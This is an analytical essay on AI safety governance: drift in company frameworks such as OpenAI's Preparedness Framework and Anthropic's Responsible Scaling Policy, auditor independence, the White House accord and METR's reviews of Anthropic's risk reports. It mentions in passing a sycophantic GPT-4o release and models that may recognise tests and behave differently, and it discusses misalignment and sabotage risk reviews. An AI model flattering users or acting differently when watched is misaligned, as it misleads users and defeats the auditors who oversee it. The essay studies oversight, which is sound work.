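A certifier could instead approve the way a vendor makes changes. The US Food and Drug Administration does this for some AI in medical devices. The manufacturer describes what it plans to change and how it will test each change. If the agency accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The AI Act has a similar rule for changes that a vendor planned and documented at the first assessment. This suits a scanner whose maker expects to retrain it on more images, but it helps less against attacks that nobody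 planned for.

### Outcomes instead of methods

Standards might age more slowly if they specified the result a company must achieve but left the method open. A rule requiring a certain type of filter goes out of date when a better filter appears or attackers learn to bypass it, while a rule prohibiting the model from helping users make a biological weapon would still make sense in either case.

An EU ban on AI systems that create sexual images of real people without their consent has applied since 2 December 2026. A vendor whose system could foreseeably produce such images needs reasonable and adequate safeguards. The regulation lists filters, refusal training and the cleaning of training data as examples but doesn't require any particular one. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood, so the requirement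 becomes stricter as methods improve, without any change to the text.

It is much harder to check, however. An inspector can find out in an afternoon whether a vendor has installed a filter. Showing that a model produces a forbidden image in fewer than one in 10,000 attempts would take about 30,000 random tests without a failure, and even those wouldn't show how often a determined attacker would succeed. The law also doesn't say what reduction is "sufficient", so the inspector and the vendor could agree on the failure rate and still disagree about whether it is legal.

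New Zealand's building code shows how a standard that specifies results can fail. In the early 1990s the country switched to a code that required results, such as walls that keep out damaging moisture, and gave builders more freedom over methods. Many builders used new kinds of cladding that let water in and trapped it. The damage often took years to appear, and repairs to tens of thousands of homes cost billions of dollars. Weak inspection and untreated timber also contributed. But inspectors had approved houses that didn't meet the code, because nobody could tell on the day of the inspection whether the walls would keep moisture out. Rare but catastrophic failures of an AI model would be at least as hard to detect.

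The AI Act is a test of how companies respond to outcome rules. Its requirements for high-risk systems state broad results, and the standards that add the methods are voluntary. In principle, companies could have complied in August 2026 without the standards, but their associations asked for a postponement until they had guidance on how to comply. Some of this may have been an excuse, but SME United, which represents small businesses, wanted to tie the duties to the standards for the same reason. A large vendor with its own researchers can benefit from choosing its own methods, but a firm with ten employees often prefers a list of things to do, even if the list will be out of date in three years.

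Standard-setters can make the result binding and treat the listed methods as one acceptable way to reach it. A company that follows the list is then presumed compliant, and a company with a better method can use it if it provides evidence. The EU's harmonised standards work this way. Someone still has to withdraw a listed method promptly when it stops working, because until then a company can follow it, fail to achieve the required result and still be presumed compliant.

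## Drift in practice and in promises

An organisation drifts when it gradually moves away from what it first agreed to do without openly deciding to abandon it. A company that hasn't installed a patch yet is late rather than drifting. If it announces that it will stop following a rule, it has repealed the rule, and critics can object. If it changes a rule because it has learned something, as NIST did when it gave up routine password changes, the revision is justified. Drift is harder to spot because each step is small and the people who take it usually have a sensible reason.

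Implementers can drift away from a written rule, or someone can weaken the rule without changing its name. Both have happened with AI companies' safety frameworks.

### When practice slips and the text stands

On 14 April 1994, two American fighter jets shot down two American army helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The weather was clear, and the crew of a radar plane was supposed to be tracking all the aircraft. Scott Snook, an army officer and organisational researcher, studied the accident in *Friendly Fire* (2000).

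The written rules required fighters to check the area before other aircraft entered it, and required everyone inside to use the same radio frequency and identification code. The helicopter crews had their own work to do and had long been flying in early, using a different frequency and code. The radar crew had come to treat helicopters as somebody else's job. None of this mattered on an ordinary day, but on the day of the accident the fighter pilots assumed that the others were following the rules and mistook the helicopters for Iraqi ones.

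Snook used the term "practical drift" for what happens when people adapt a rule to their own work, nothing bad happens, and the adaptation becomes normal. This becomes dangerous when somebody else relies on the original rule.

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, provides a mild example. Its public log (Anthropic, 2026) includes an October 2024 review of how well the company had followed the policy's first version. The review found four shortfalls. One round of tests was three days late, staff had replaced some of the specified test tasks, some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and the tests in one area were not designed to establish the required safety margin.

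Anthropic judged that none of these posed more than minimal risk, which seems fair for a delay of three days. However, in three of the four cases, the company responded partly by changing or clarifying the text. For example, it extended the interval between tests from three months to six because the shorter interval had led to rushed work. That change may well have been right, but a company that regularly rewrites its rules to fit what its staff already do will always appear to comply.

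### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published its first framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, in December 2023 and replaced it in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously said it would not release a model that presented more than a "medium risk". The replacement, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), has two capability levels, High and Critical. OpenAI can release a model with High capability once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

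This is a smaller change than it sounds. The old limit applied to the risk remaining after safeguards, so a dangerous model with good safeguards could already have passed. But OpenAI now has to decide what counts as "sufficiently" without a named level of remaining risk to compare against. The company wrote in its change log that it dropped the terms "low" and "medium" because they played no part in its work.

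The new clause on rivals more clearly loosens OpenAI's commitments. If another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own. It must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim. These conditions are substantial, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. OpenAI reasons that a rival's release could raise the danger to everyone and limit what OpenAI's safeguards can achieve.

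OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company said it would handle persuasion through its Model Spec, limits on political use and investigations of misuse. It argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the remedies lie with society. The blogger thezvi replied in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that even if society needs to act, OpenAI is not excused from acting too. He pointed out that the old Critical threshold described content persuasive enough to move almost anyone to action.

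In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, another critic, ailabwatch, thought the new version was clearly better overall, partly because it takes seriously the risk of a misaligned model being used inside the company. But the critic didn't consider it much of a commitment, because it doesn't specify how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work.

Under the framework's 2025 text, if a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out this level for its upcoming model Astra, though it had not made a final determination.

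OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, put its largest planned training run on hold, and paused Astra work that did not meet new security requirements. The company estimated that monitoring would add about 20% to the computing power used by the monitored activities. These measures were substantial, but some Astra training continued.

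OpenAI can reasonably say that the halt applies to a model that has reached the threshold, and that Astra only might have reached it. But a reader of the 2025 text could not have predicted whether "cannot rule out" would lead to a full or partial halt. OpenAI also said in writing that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but in August 2026 it still described the update as future work.

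### Anthropic's rewrite

The opening of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" safeguards keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and has amended it four times since. The July version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

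Williams and Freund compare the versions in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic kept the protections it already had, but no longer promises to pause if it can't keep risks acceptable. Security strong enough to stop a government from stealing a model is now only a recommendation to the industry. In exchange, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months and a list of safety goals it describes as non-binding.

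Anthropic (2026) gives several reasons. Its tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade governments and other companies to act. Governments moved slowly. Some of the strongest safeguards may be impossible for one company alone, and Anthropic cites a RAND report that calls the highest level of security "currently not possible". The company also argues that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace, though it acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen".

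In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many outsiders believe Anthropic broke its word, and that some now consider all such company commitments worthless. Williams and Freund are milder, but they worry that the company is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks and that others will copy the retreat without the new reporting. They add that if the problem is collective, Anthropic should by its own logic push harder for regulation.

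By the definition used here, dropping the pause was an open repeal, since Anthropic announced and explained it. An earlier change looks more like drift. The 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in response to a competitor only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. Williams and Freund found that the next version, in 2024, broadened this exception so that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. This clause was in a footnote, and the change log doesn't list it among that version's most notable changes. The headline promise to pause stayed in place for another 16 months, and many readers took it to be unconditional.

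The old policy also required Anthropic to make a written case that it had dealt with the risks of misalignment if a model could do the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold, but that ruling it out was getting harder. Two weeks later the company rewrote the policy, replacing the threshold with a higher one and dropping the requirement. Anthropic had voluntarily published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, and its new risk reports cover some of the same ground. Still, it should expect suspicion for changing the threshold just as its models were approaching it.

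### A revision that became stricter

Anthropic's April 2026 amendment, by contrast, strengthened oversight. It gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the company's board, the power to request an outside review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers. Previously, the policy required an outside review only when a report covered an extremely capable model and Anthropic had removed significant information from the public version.

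A single revision can also tighten one rule and loosen another. In July Anthropic began requiring itself to disclose when it removes material from a public risk report. The same revision reduced the number of people who must see the complete text, from all staff with ordinary clearance to at least 200 employees. Anthropic said the company was growing and some of the information was highly sensitive.

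### Changes without a stated reason

While Stelling and colleagues were scoring 12 companies' frameworks, xAI and Google DeepMind published new versions of theirs. The researchers found weaker wording in both, with no clear justification for it.

| Company and subject | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| xAI: telling law enforcement about a threat | Would notify "immediately" | "May notify" |
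| xAI: safeguard tests by outsiders | A commitment to have them | No commitment |
| Google DeepMind: updating the argument that a model is safe | "Will be updated" | "May be updated if deemed necessary" |
| Google DeepMind: AI that speeds up AI research | Example of twice the 2020–2024 rate | "Substantially accelerating from historical rates" |
| Google DeepMind: who oversees decisions | Three named councils | "Appropriate governance function" |

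The changes lowered both companies' scores on several criteria. This doesn't necessarily mean that either company has become less careful, because the scores assess only documents. Google DeepMind's new version also covers harmful manipulation, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the evaluation organisation METR. That is close to the subject OpenAI had removed.

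Stelling and colleagues make the narrower complaint that, without a change log and stated reasons, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has learned something or is loosening its commitments. They contrast these two revisions with Anthropic's, which removed a bigger promise but came with a long public explanation. Revision itself is normal, since METR's comparison found that all 12 companies had provisions for updating their frameworks.

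Changes in scores are a less reliable sign of drift. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academic researchers compile, rates how much AI developers disclose on a scale from 0 to 100. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in the 2025 edition. But the researchers had changed the criteria, adding questions about how companies acquire data and monitor use, and they scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Scores ranged from 95 for IBM to 14 for xAI and Midjourney, so the average depends heavily on which companies are included. Companies may well have become more secretive, but the 18-point fall doesn't measure by how much. A fairer test would compare the same companies on the questions that both editions share.

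### Do promises tied to rivals ratchet downwards?

Like OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta measure their duties against other companies. Google DeepMind's framework lets it justify a release by comparing the added risk with that of competitors' models. Meta's strictest threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so a rival's release could remove the restriction without any decision by Meta. Stelling and colleagues report a concern among researchers that such clauses could let standards fall across companies.

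1. Each leading company may relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without them.
2. Sooner or later some rival will do this.
3. Companies under commercial pressure will use the permission.
4. Nothing pulls the standards back up with similar force.

If all four are true, a single defection can release everyone, including companies that would never have moved first.

OpenAI's rule lets a company lower its protections in response to a rival, but only if it stays more protective than that rival. Suppose five companies follow this rule and rate 70 on an invented scale of protection. If a newcomer releases an equally capable model that rates 20, all five could drop to 21. The rule prevents a race to zero, but the least careful company still determines how far the others can drop.

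OpenAI's other main condition, that the overall risk must not meaningfully increase, should stop most of this fall, but it works poorly if each company applies it separately. Suppose the newcomer's model leads to 100 attacks a year, and each company that relaxes adds eight. The first can call 8% a small increase. By the time the fifth relaxes, there are already 132 attacks a year, so its eight add only 6%, even though the five companies together have added 40 attacks a year.

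A careless rival will almost certainly appear, since developers of open-weight models have tended to trail the leaders fairly closely and anyone can remove the safeguards from a downloaded copy.

It is less certain whether the others would then relax. A company that uses OpenAI's clause has to say so in public, its customers may object, and some laws now penalise companies for breaking their own frameworks. OpenAI slowed its training in August 2026, at considerable cost, while its competitors carried on, which is some evidence against the premise. But it did so just after a security incident involving Hugging Face, when it had other reasons to be careful.

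Promises that depend on what competitors do can also raise standards. Anthropic's policy commits the company to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead and cannot yet make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If all competitors with such models can make that case, Anthropic must match their overall level of protection or delay. If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to do so.

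These upward commitments are weaker than they look, because on paper one company's bad behaviour can loosen Anthropic's obligations more than one company's good behaviour can tighten them. One duty to delay applies only if Anthropic has clear evidence that nobody else is close, and the other only if it has strong evidence about every competitor, so a single careless or secretive company can prevent both from applying. A single company's better safeguard can trigger Anthropic's promise to copy it, but that promise doesn't necessarily delay a release.

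### Is a conditional promise worth more?

Defenders of conditional promises reply that an unconditional one is worth little if the company won't keep it. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. Williams and Freund see three options that Anthropic had, and they prefer the third. It could keep the promise and pause, which it believed would make it lose its ability to do safety research. It could keep the promise and use the escape clause, which would tempt it to argue that its own contribution to the danger was small. Or it could drop the promise and explain why.

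An unrealistic promise can also distort the evidence. If crossing a threshold would require a ruinous pause, the company has a reason to conclude that its model hasn't crossed it. A company that can admit to a danger without having to stop may describe the danger more honestly.

The strength of this reply depends on how often the conditions would be met. Suppose a company has a 20% chance of keeping an unconditional promise to pause when it matters, and an 80% chance of keeping a conditional one if the conditions are met. If the conditions have a 50% chance of being met, the conditional promise leads to a pause 40% of the time, twice as often as the unconditional one. If they have only a 10% chance, it leads to a pause 8% of the time, less than half as often. The conditions in Anthropic's policy are demanding, so their chance of being met may be closer to 10% than to 50%.

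Even a promise that a company would probably break has some value, because breaking it is embarrassing. Williams and Freund note that releasing a model in breach of the old policy would have drawn public scrutiny and perhaps government action. They doubt that a report admitting to unacceptable risk would have the same effect. But regulators who believed the old promise might have put off writing rules.

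### How to judge a revision

A reader of a new framework version can first check whether the company announced the change and listed the differences. Anthropic publishes marked-up comparisons for most of its smaller revisions, which are better evidence than a summary because the company doesn't choose what to mention. Comparing the new text with the first version also helps, because small changes can add up to a large one. Anthropic's policy, for example, has had nine versions since 2023.

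It also matters whether outsiders can check the reason for a change. Anyone can look up whether RAND considers a level of security impossible, but it is much harder to check a company's belief that its rivals would race ahead if it paused. In May 2025, the month it first applied its security standard for more dangerous models, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the attackers that the standard had to stop. It argued that the few employees able to steal a model added little to the risk. Experts can dispute that argument, whereas an unexplained change from "would" to "may" gives them no argument to dispute.

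A protection dropped from a company's voluntary framework may also survive elsewhere. OpenAI has dropped the threshold at which persuasive ability alone would have counted against a release, but it still restricts political uses of its products. Companies now also publish separate documents for legal purposes, and a promise missing from the voluntary framework may still be a legal duty. OpenAI (2026) issued such a document in May to explain how its practices fit the rules in California and the EU.

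Finally, it matters who approved the change. Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose revisions, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. This is better than leaving the decision to the team whose launch depends on it. But the trust only advises on revisions, and the board that approves a weaker promise is also responsible for the company's commercial success.

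## Who checks, and what makes a check reliable

Anyone can compare two versions of a published safety framework, but only someone with access to the company can find out whether its staff follow either of them. The public therefore has to rely on auditors. Different audits establish quite different things, so people who hear only that a company "passed" may assume too much.

### What an audit can establish

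At a minimum, an auditor can establish that documents exist. For example, a vendor might have a rule that staff must test every model update for hacking ability before release. The auditor would read the rule, see that a manager has signed it, and mark the requirement as met.

To establish that the control operates, the auditor has to look at what staff did. She might pick ten updates and compare the date of each test with the date of release. This is much better evidence, but a sample can miss failures. If the vendor skips the test for one update in ten, a random sample of ten updates will include no skipped tests about 35% of the time (0.9^10).

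Establishing that the model is safe is harder still. The auditor would have to judge whether the test detects hacking ability, whether the safeguards would stop a determined attacker, and whether the model has dangerous abilities that nobody thought to test for. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers documents and controls but does not resolve these questions.

Good evidence about one model can mislead people about the whole company, as can a certificate that leaves out the riskiest model. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call this sort of mistake an "abstraction error". They want auditors to examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally, its information security and how it makes safety decisions.

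### Five conditions for a reliable check

Auditors need access to information that isn't public. Brundage and colleagues find that most outside assessments of AI rely on public information and products. Such sources rarely show exactly how a company ran a test, or whether it softened or withheld a bad result.

Competent assessors are scarce because the work combines two professions. Avani Desai, who runs the certification firm Schellman, argues in Fortune that technical evaluators understand how models behave and how people attack them, while assurance professionals know how to examine controls and evidence. Neither background alone qualifies someone to assess everything.

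The auditor also has to be independent enough to deliver bad news. A company can compromise an auditor through fees, shares or the promise of more work. It is hard to find auditors who are both independent and competent, because many of the people who understand advanced models best have worked for the companies that build them. Brundage and colleagues recommend a cooling-off period for anyone who moves between a company and an auditor, in either direction. This would protect independence but further reduce the small number of experts available to do audits.

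An auditor without a standard can describe what she found but has no agreed basis for calling it a failure. The company can dispute every criticism, and different auditors' reports on different companies may not be comparable.

Finally, somebody has to act on the result. Even a competent, honest auditor can be ineffective if its findings never delay a launch, prevent a sale or lead to a fine. OpenAI, for example, launched the sycophantic version of GPT-4o even though its expert testers had doubts about it.

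### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on auditors' independence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories with a high potential to pollute must submit a yearly report from a private auditor. Each factory traditionally chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose their licence for false reports. Yet regulators, auditors and factories all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) on average, which was less than it usually cost to take and analyse the required samples, so some auditors had probably not taken them.

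Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the state's pollution regulator. They randomly divided 473 plants into a group of 233 under new rules and a control group of 240 under the old ones, and followed them for two years. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
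- A common pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, typically within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old rules, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. Many were just below it, where they looked believable and attracted little attention. The new rules cut these false readings by 80%, to about 6% of readings.

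The researchers also compared auditors' readings with repeat measurements. In the control group, auditors' readings were on average 0.30 standard deviations too low (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The new rules raised auditors' readings by 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations, which closed 50% to 70% of the gap.

Some firms audited plants in both groups during the same year, and these firms reported more truthfully under the new rules. The improvement therefore didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

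A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the group with the new rules. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, which makes sense because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for them. The audits worked partly because an honest report could lead to penalties.

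Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped by itself. They also expect the changes to depend on each other. For example, higher fees without repeat measurements would let an auditor keep the money and invent the numbers.

### What carries over to AI companies

Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other industries. But similar problems occur in sophisticated markets, so they could also affect an AI company's auditors, even if those auditors have international reputations to protect and a small firm selling cheap pollution reports does not. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of credit ratings for the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the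 company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

A common pool would be fairly easy to copy, since a few rich AI companies could pay into a fund that somebody else controls. The evaluation nonprofit METR goes further and accepts no payment for its assessments. It is funded by donations, according to Chan and Huamani in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*. But AI companies give it access to models and let it use them for free, for research and engineering as well as evaluations. A company could still pressure METR by withdrawing access that would be hard to replace.

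Random assignment is more difficult. In the experiment's first year, 42 audit firms worked for the plants, but perhaps only a handful of organisations could assess a leading AI company in depth, and some of them already work with several of the companies. If three auditors shared six companies, barring one auditor for leniency would remove a third of the capacity. Even without random assignment, somebody other than the company could still choose the auditor.

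Repeat checks would help less if an auditor delivers one overall judgement instead of many measurements. With a 20% chance of a repeat visit for each reading, a Gujarati auditor who invented ten readings had an 89% chance that engineers would repeat at least one (1 − 0.8^10). At the same rate, an AI auditor who writes one dishonest conclusion a year would face a 20% chance of a repeat check. Pollution has an agreed unit, so a large discrepancy suggests that one of the readings is wrong, but two honest experts can disagree about the same evidence on an AI model.

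A second team could still check parts of an AI audit this way, by rerunning a random sample of the safety tests or reading a sample of incident records to see whether the first team described them fairly. Surprise is harder to arrange. The repeat visits in Gujarat were unannounced because plants knew when their auditor was coming and could switch on their pollution controls for the day. An auditor can surprise an AI company too, but the model may still recognise a test and behave differently.

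### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a one-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the National Law Review, it describes four layers of checking. A company monitors its models with internal controls during training and use. An internal team checks whether these controls work. An outside auditor or evaluator checks again. An independent committee of the company's board receives the findings and makes sure that staff fix the problems.

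The companies' commitments are legally voluntary. The accord contains no penalties and assigns no agency to supervise compliance. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that Trump called the commitments "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing.

It also had no dates until 3 December, when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed on some with the government. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

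| What each company has promised | By |
|---|---|
| Set up a team of its own to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Present a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene an independent board committee to check that it is keeping to the accord | 31 January 2027 |

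As Stan notes, the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could meet every deadline in the table and still have no audit report at the end of 2027.

The companies will also hire their auditors a month before the standards are due, so an auditor may have to agree on scope and price before anyone knows what the controls must achieve. Because the standards are internal, a company could set itself a lenient one, and an auditor could truthfully report that the company meets it.

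### Should the standards have come first?

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, welcomes the accord but objects that it doesn't define who may audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. Her example of a conflict is a firm that helps design a company's controls and later assesses them. Hiring auditors before the standards exist makes this more likely, because a company short of time may ask its new auditor to help write them.

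Desai has a commercial interest in stricter rules on qualifications and accreditation. Her firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI audits and has certified companies including Anthropic to ISO/IEC 42001, so such rules would probably bring it business and exclude some competitors. Her description of the gap is still accurate. The National Law Review lists much the same omissions and adds that companies don't have to publish the audit reports, so the public may have to rely on the companies' own accounts of the results.

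There is a good case for starting audits before detailed rules exist. Nobody has much experience of auditing these companies, so a committee that wrote the rules first would have to guess which evidence is useful and what an auditor can realistically check. Early audits could show what the standards should contain. The EU waited for standards before applying its high-risk rules and ended up postponing them. The accord allows for its steps to become law later.

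Weak early audits could become the model for later ones. Companies used to a narrow scope and a friendly auditor will have reasons to defend both. Publishing the audits, which the accord does not address, would reduce this risk more than reordering the deadlines would, because outsiders could see which questions an auditor never asked.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic shows what an outside check can achieve before a standard is settled. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which covers the risks from its models, has a section on misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. The section breaks its argument into eight claims, such as that models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. It also lists weaknesses in the argument, including the possibility that models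 recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that section for METR in October. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, but did neither. The reviewers made minor changes after Anthropic commented, but changed none of their conclusions.

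Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July. They based this mainly on the limits of what the models could do, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. That argument gets weaker as models become more capable. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

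The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was therefore useful even though METR ran no tests of its own, but readers can't judge the examples for themselves.

In November, METR did a second review, with more access, of the section on models that automate research. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that catastrophic risk was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An outside reviewer can thus accept a company's conclusion about safety and still question whether the company is applying its own rules correctly.

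The terms of METR's work changed considerably within a few weeks:

| METR's work | What METR could see | Anthropic's power over publication |
|---|---|---|
| October review | The internal risk report | Could veto the review or redact any part |
| November review | A private version of the report and extensive other internal data | Could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so |
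| Embedded team, announced 15 October | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | No veto; can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly dispute |

METR's embedded team at Anthropic has six people, with company computers and office space, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. The team cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Other evaluators work under tighter restrictions. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

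These changes support the argument for starting before the rules are settled, but NDTV, citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. The companies also still choose their own evaluators. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) lists expertise and independence as requirements and rules out evaluators who own Anthropic shares. But a company choosing among several independent evaluators can still pick the one it expects to be most sympathetic.

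Six people may also be too few. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, points out that large banks have teams of resident examiners. He expects METR's staff to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. His company sells security services, but the concern is reasonable because more access means more material to read, and someone has to decide what to skip.

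### What stays unpublished

Greater access can make a report harder for others to check, because the most informative evidence is often the most sensitive. Alongside its November review, METR published an estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR had spent about 11 weeks with internal data and interviewed staff, but Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

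Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended this decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up, which would increase the danger METR was worried about. Both reasons may be sincere, but an outsider can't tell which one explains a particular redaction, and a company could use the safety reason to hide something merely embarrassing.

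METR's right to disclose that redactions affected its findings is a partial remedy. METR had already tried a similar approach in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Readers still don't see the evidence, but they know whether the published argument is complete.

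An auditor can also keep its first opinion public after revising it. METR (2026) published both an original and an updated review of part of Anthropic's February risk report, and recommends the original, which covers the report as METR first received it. Publishing both lets readers see what changed after the first review.

Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full text to boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators, and a redacted version to the public. A regulator who reads both could judge whether the company has removed too much.

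### Levels of assurance and the Illinois law

Because audits differ in depth, Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" that would tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves. Auditors at the lower levels rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess a particular system, while those at the higher levels take less on trust and examine the whole organisation. At level 4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

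Level 1 matched the best practice in January 2026. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for all developers of leading models, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Level 2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at its risks. METR's October review relied entirely on a document that Anthropic had written, while the embedded team seems closer to level 2. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

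The levels would make it harder for a company to present a light review as a thorough one. But they describe only how deeply an auditor looked, so a company could advertise a level 2 audit that went badly. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI, including METR, and would gain from a larger market for audits. The paper also proposes a body to supervise the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees the accountants of US public companies, that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

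An Illinois law signed in July will require large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). It is the first state law to do so. Developers and auditors have about a year to prepare, and the audits under the White House accord could serve as practice.

A yearly audit may still be too infrequent. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, because the company changes the model, the software around it or the way people use it. They recommend that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds, and that the finding lapse when those conditions change. A major release or a serious incident would trigger a new review. Suppose an auditor approves a model in January 2028 on the condition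 that it can't run programs on its own, and the vendor adds that ability in March. The approval would lapse at once, but a company following only a yearly schedule could wait another ten months for its next audit.

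## What has made implementers update

Telling implementers about a problem often isn't enough to make them update, as researchers found when they emailed the operators of servers with the Heartbleed flaw. Governments, large buyers, browser makers and courts have used stronger methods. Most of the evidence on how well these methods work comes from computer security.

### Deadlines for US agencies

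The US cybersecurity agency CISA can issue directives that civilian federal agencies must follow by law. According to CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2021), CISA's predecessor found in 2015 that agencies sometimes took 200 to 300 days to fix a flaw, and ordered them to fix critical flaws faster. Four years later, an official told FedTech (2019) that often only a handful of critical flaws remained unfixed after the deadline.

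A 2021 directive created the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue and gave federal agencies a due date for fixing each flaw in it. In *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog*, Edwards (2024) used external scans of the whole internet by his employer, Bitsight, to compare agencies with organisations for which the dates were only advice. Agencies fixed 63% more of the flaws on time, a difference of about 15 percentage points. For critical flaws with a one-week deadline, agencies met the deadline 53.6% of the time, compared with 34.2% for other organisations.

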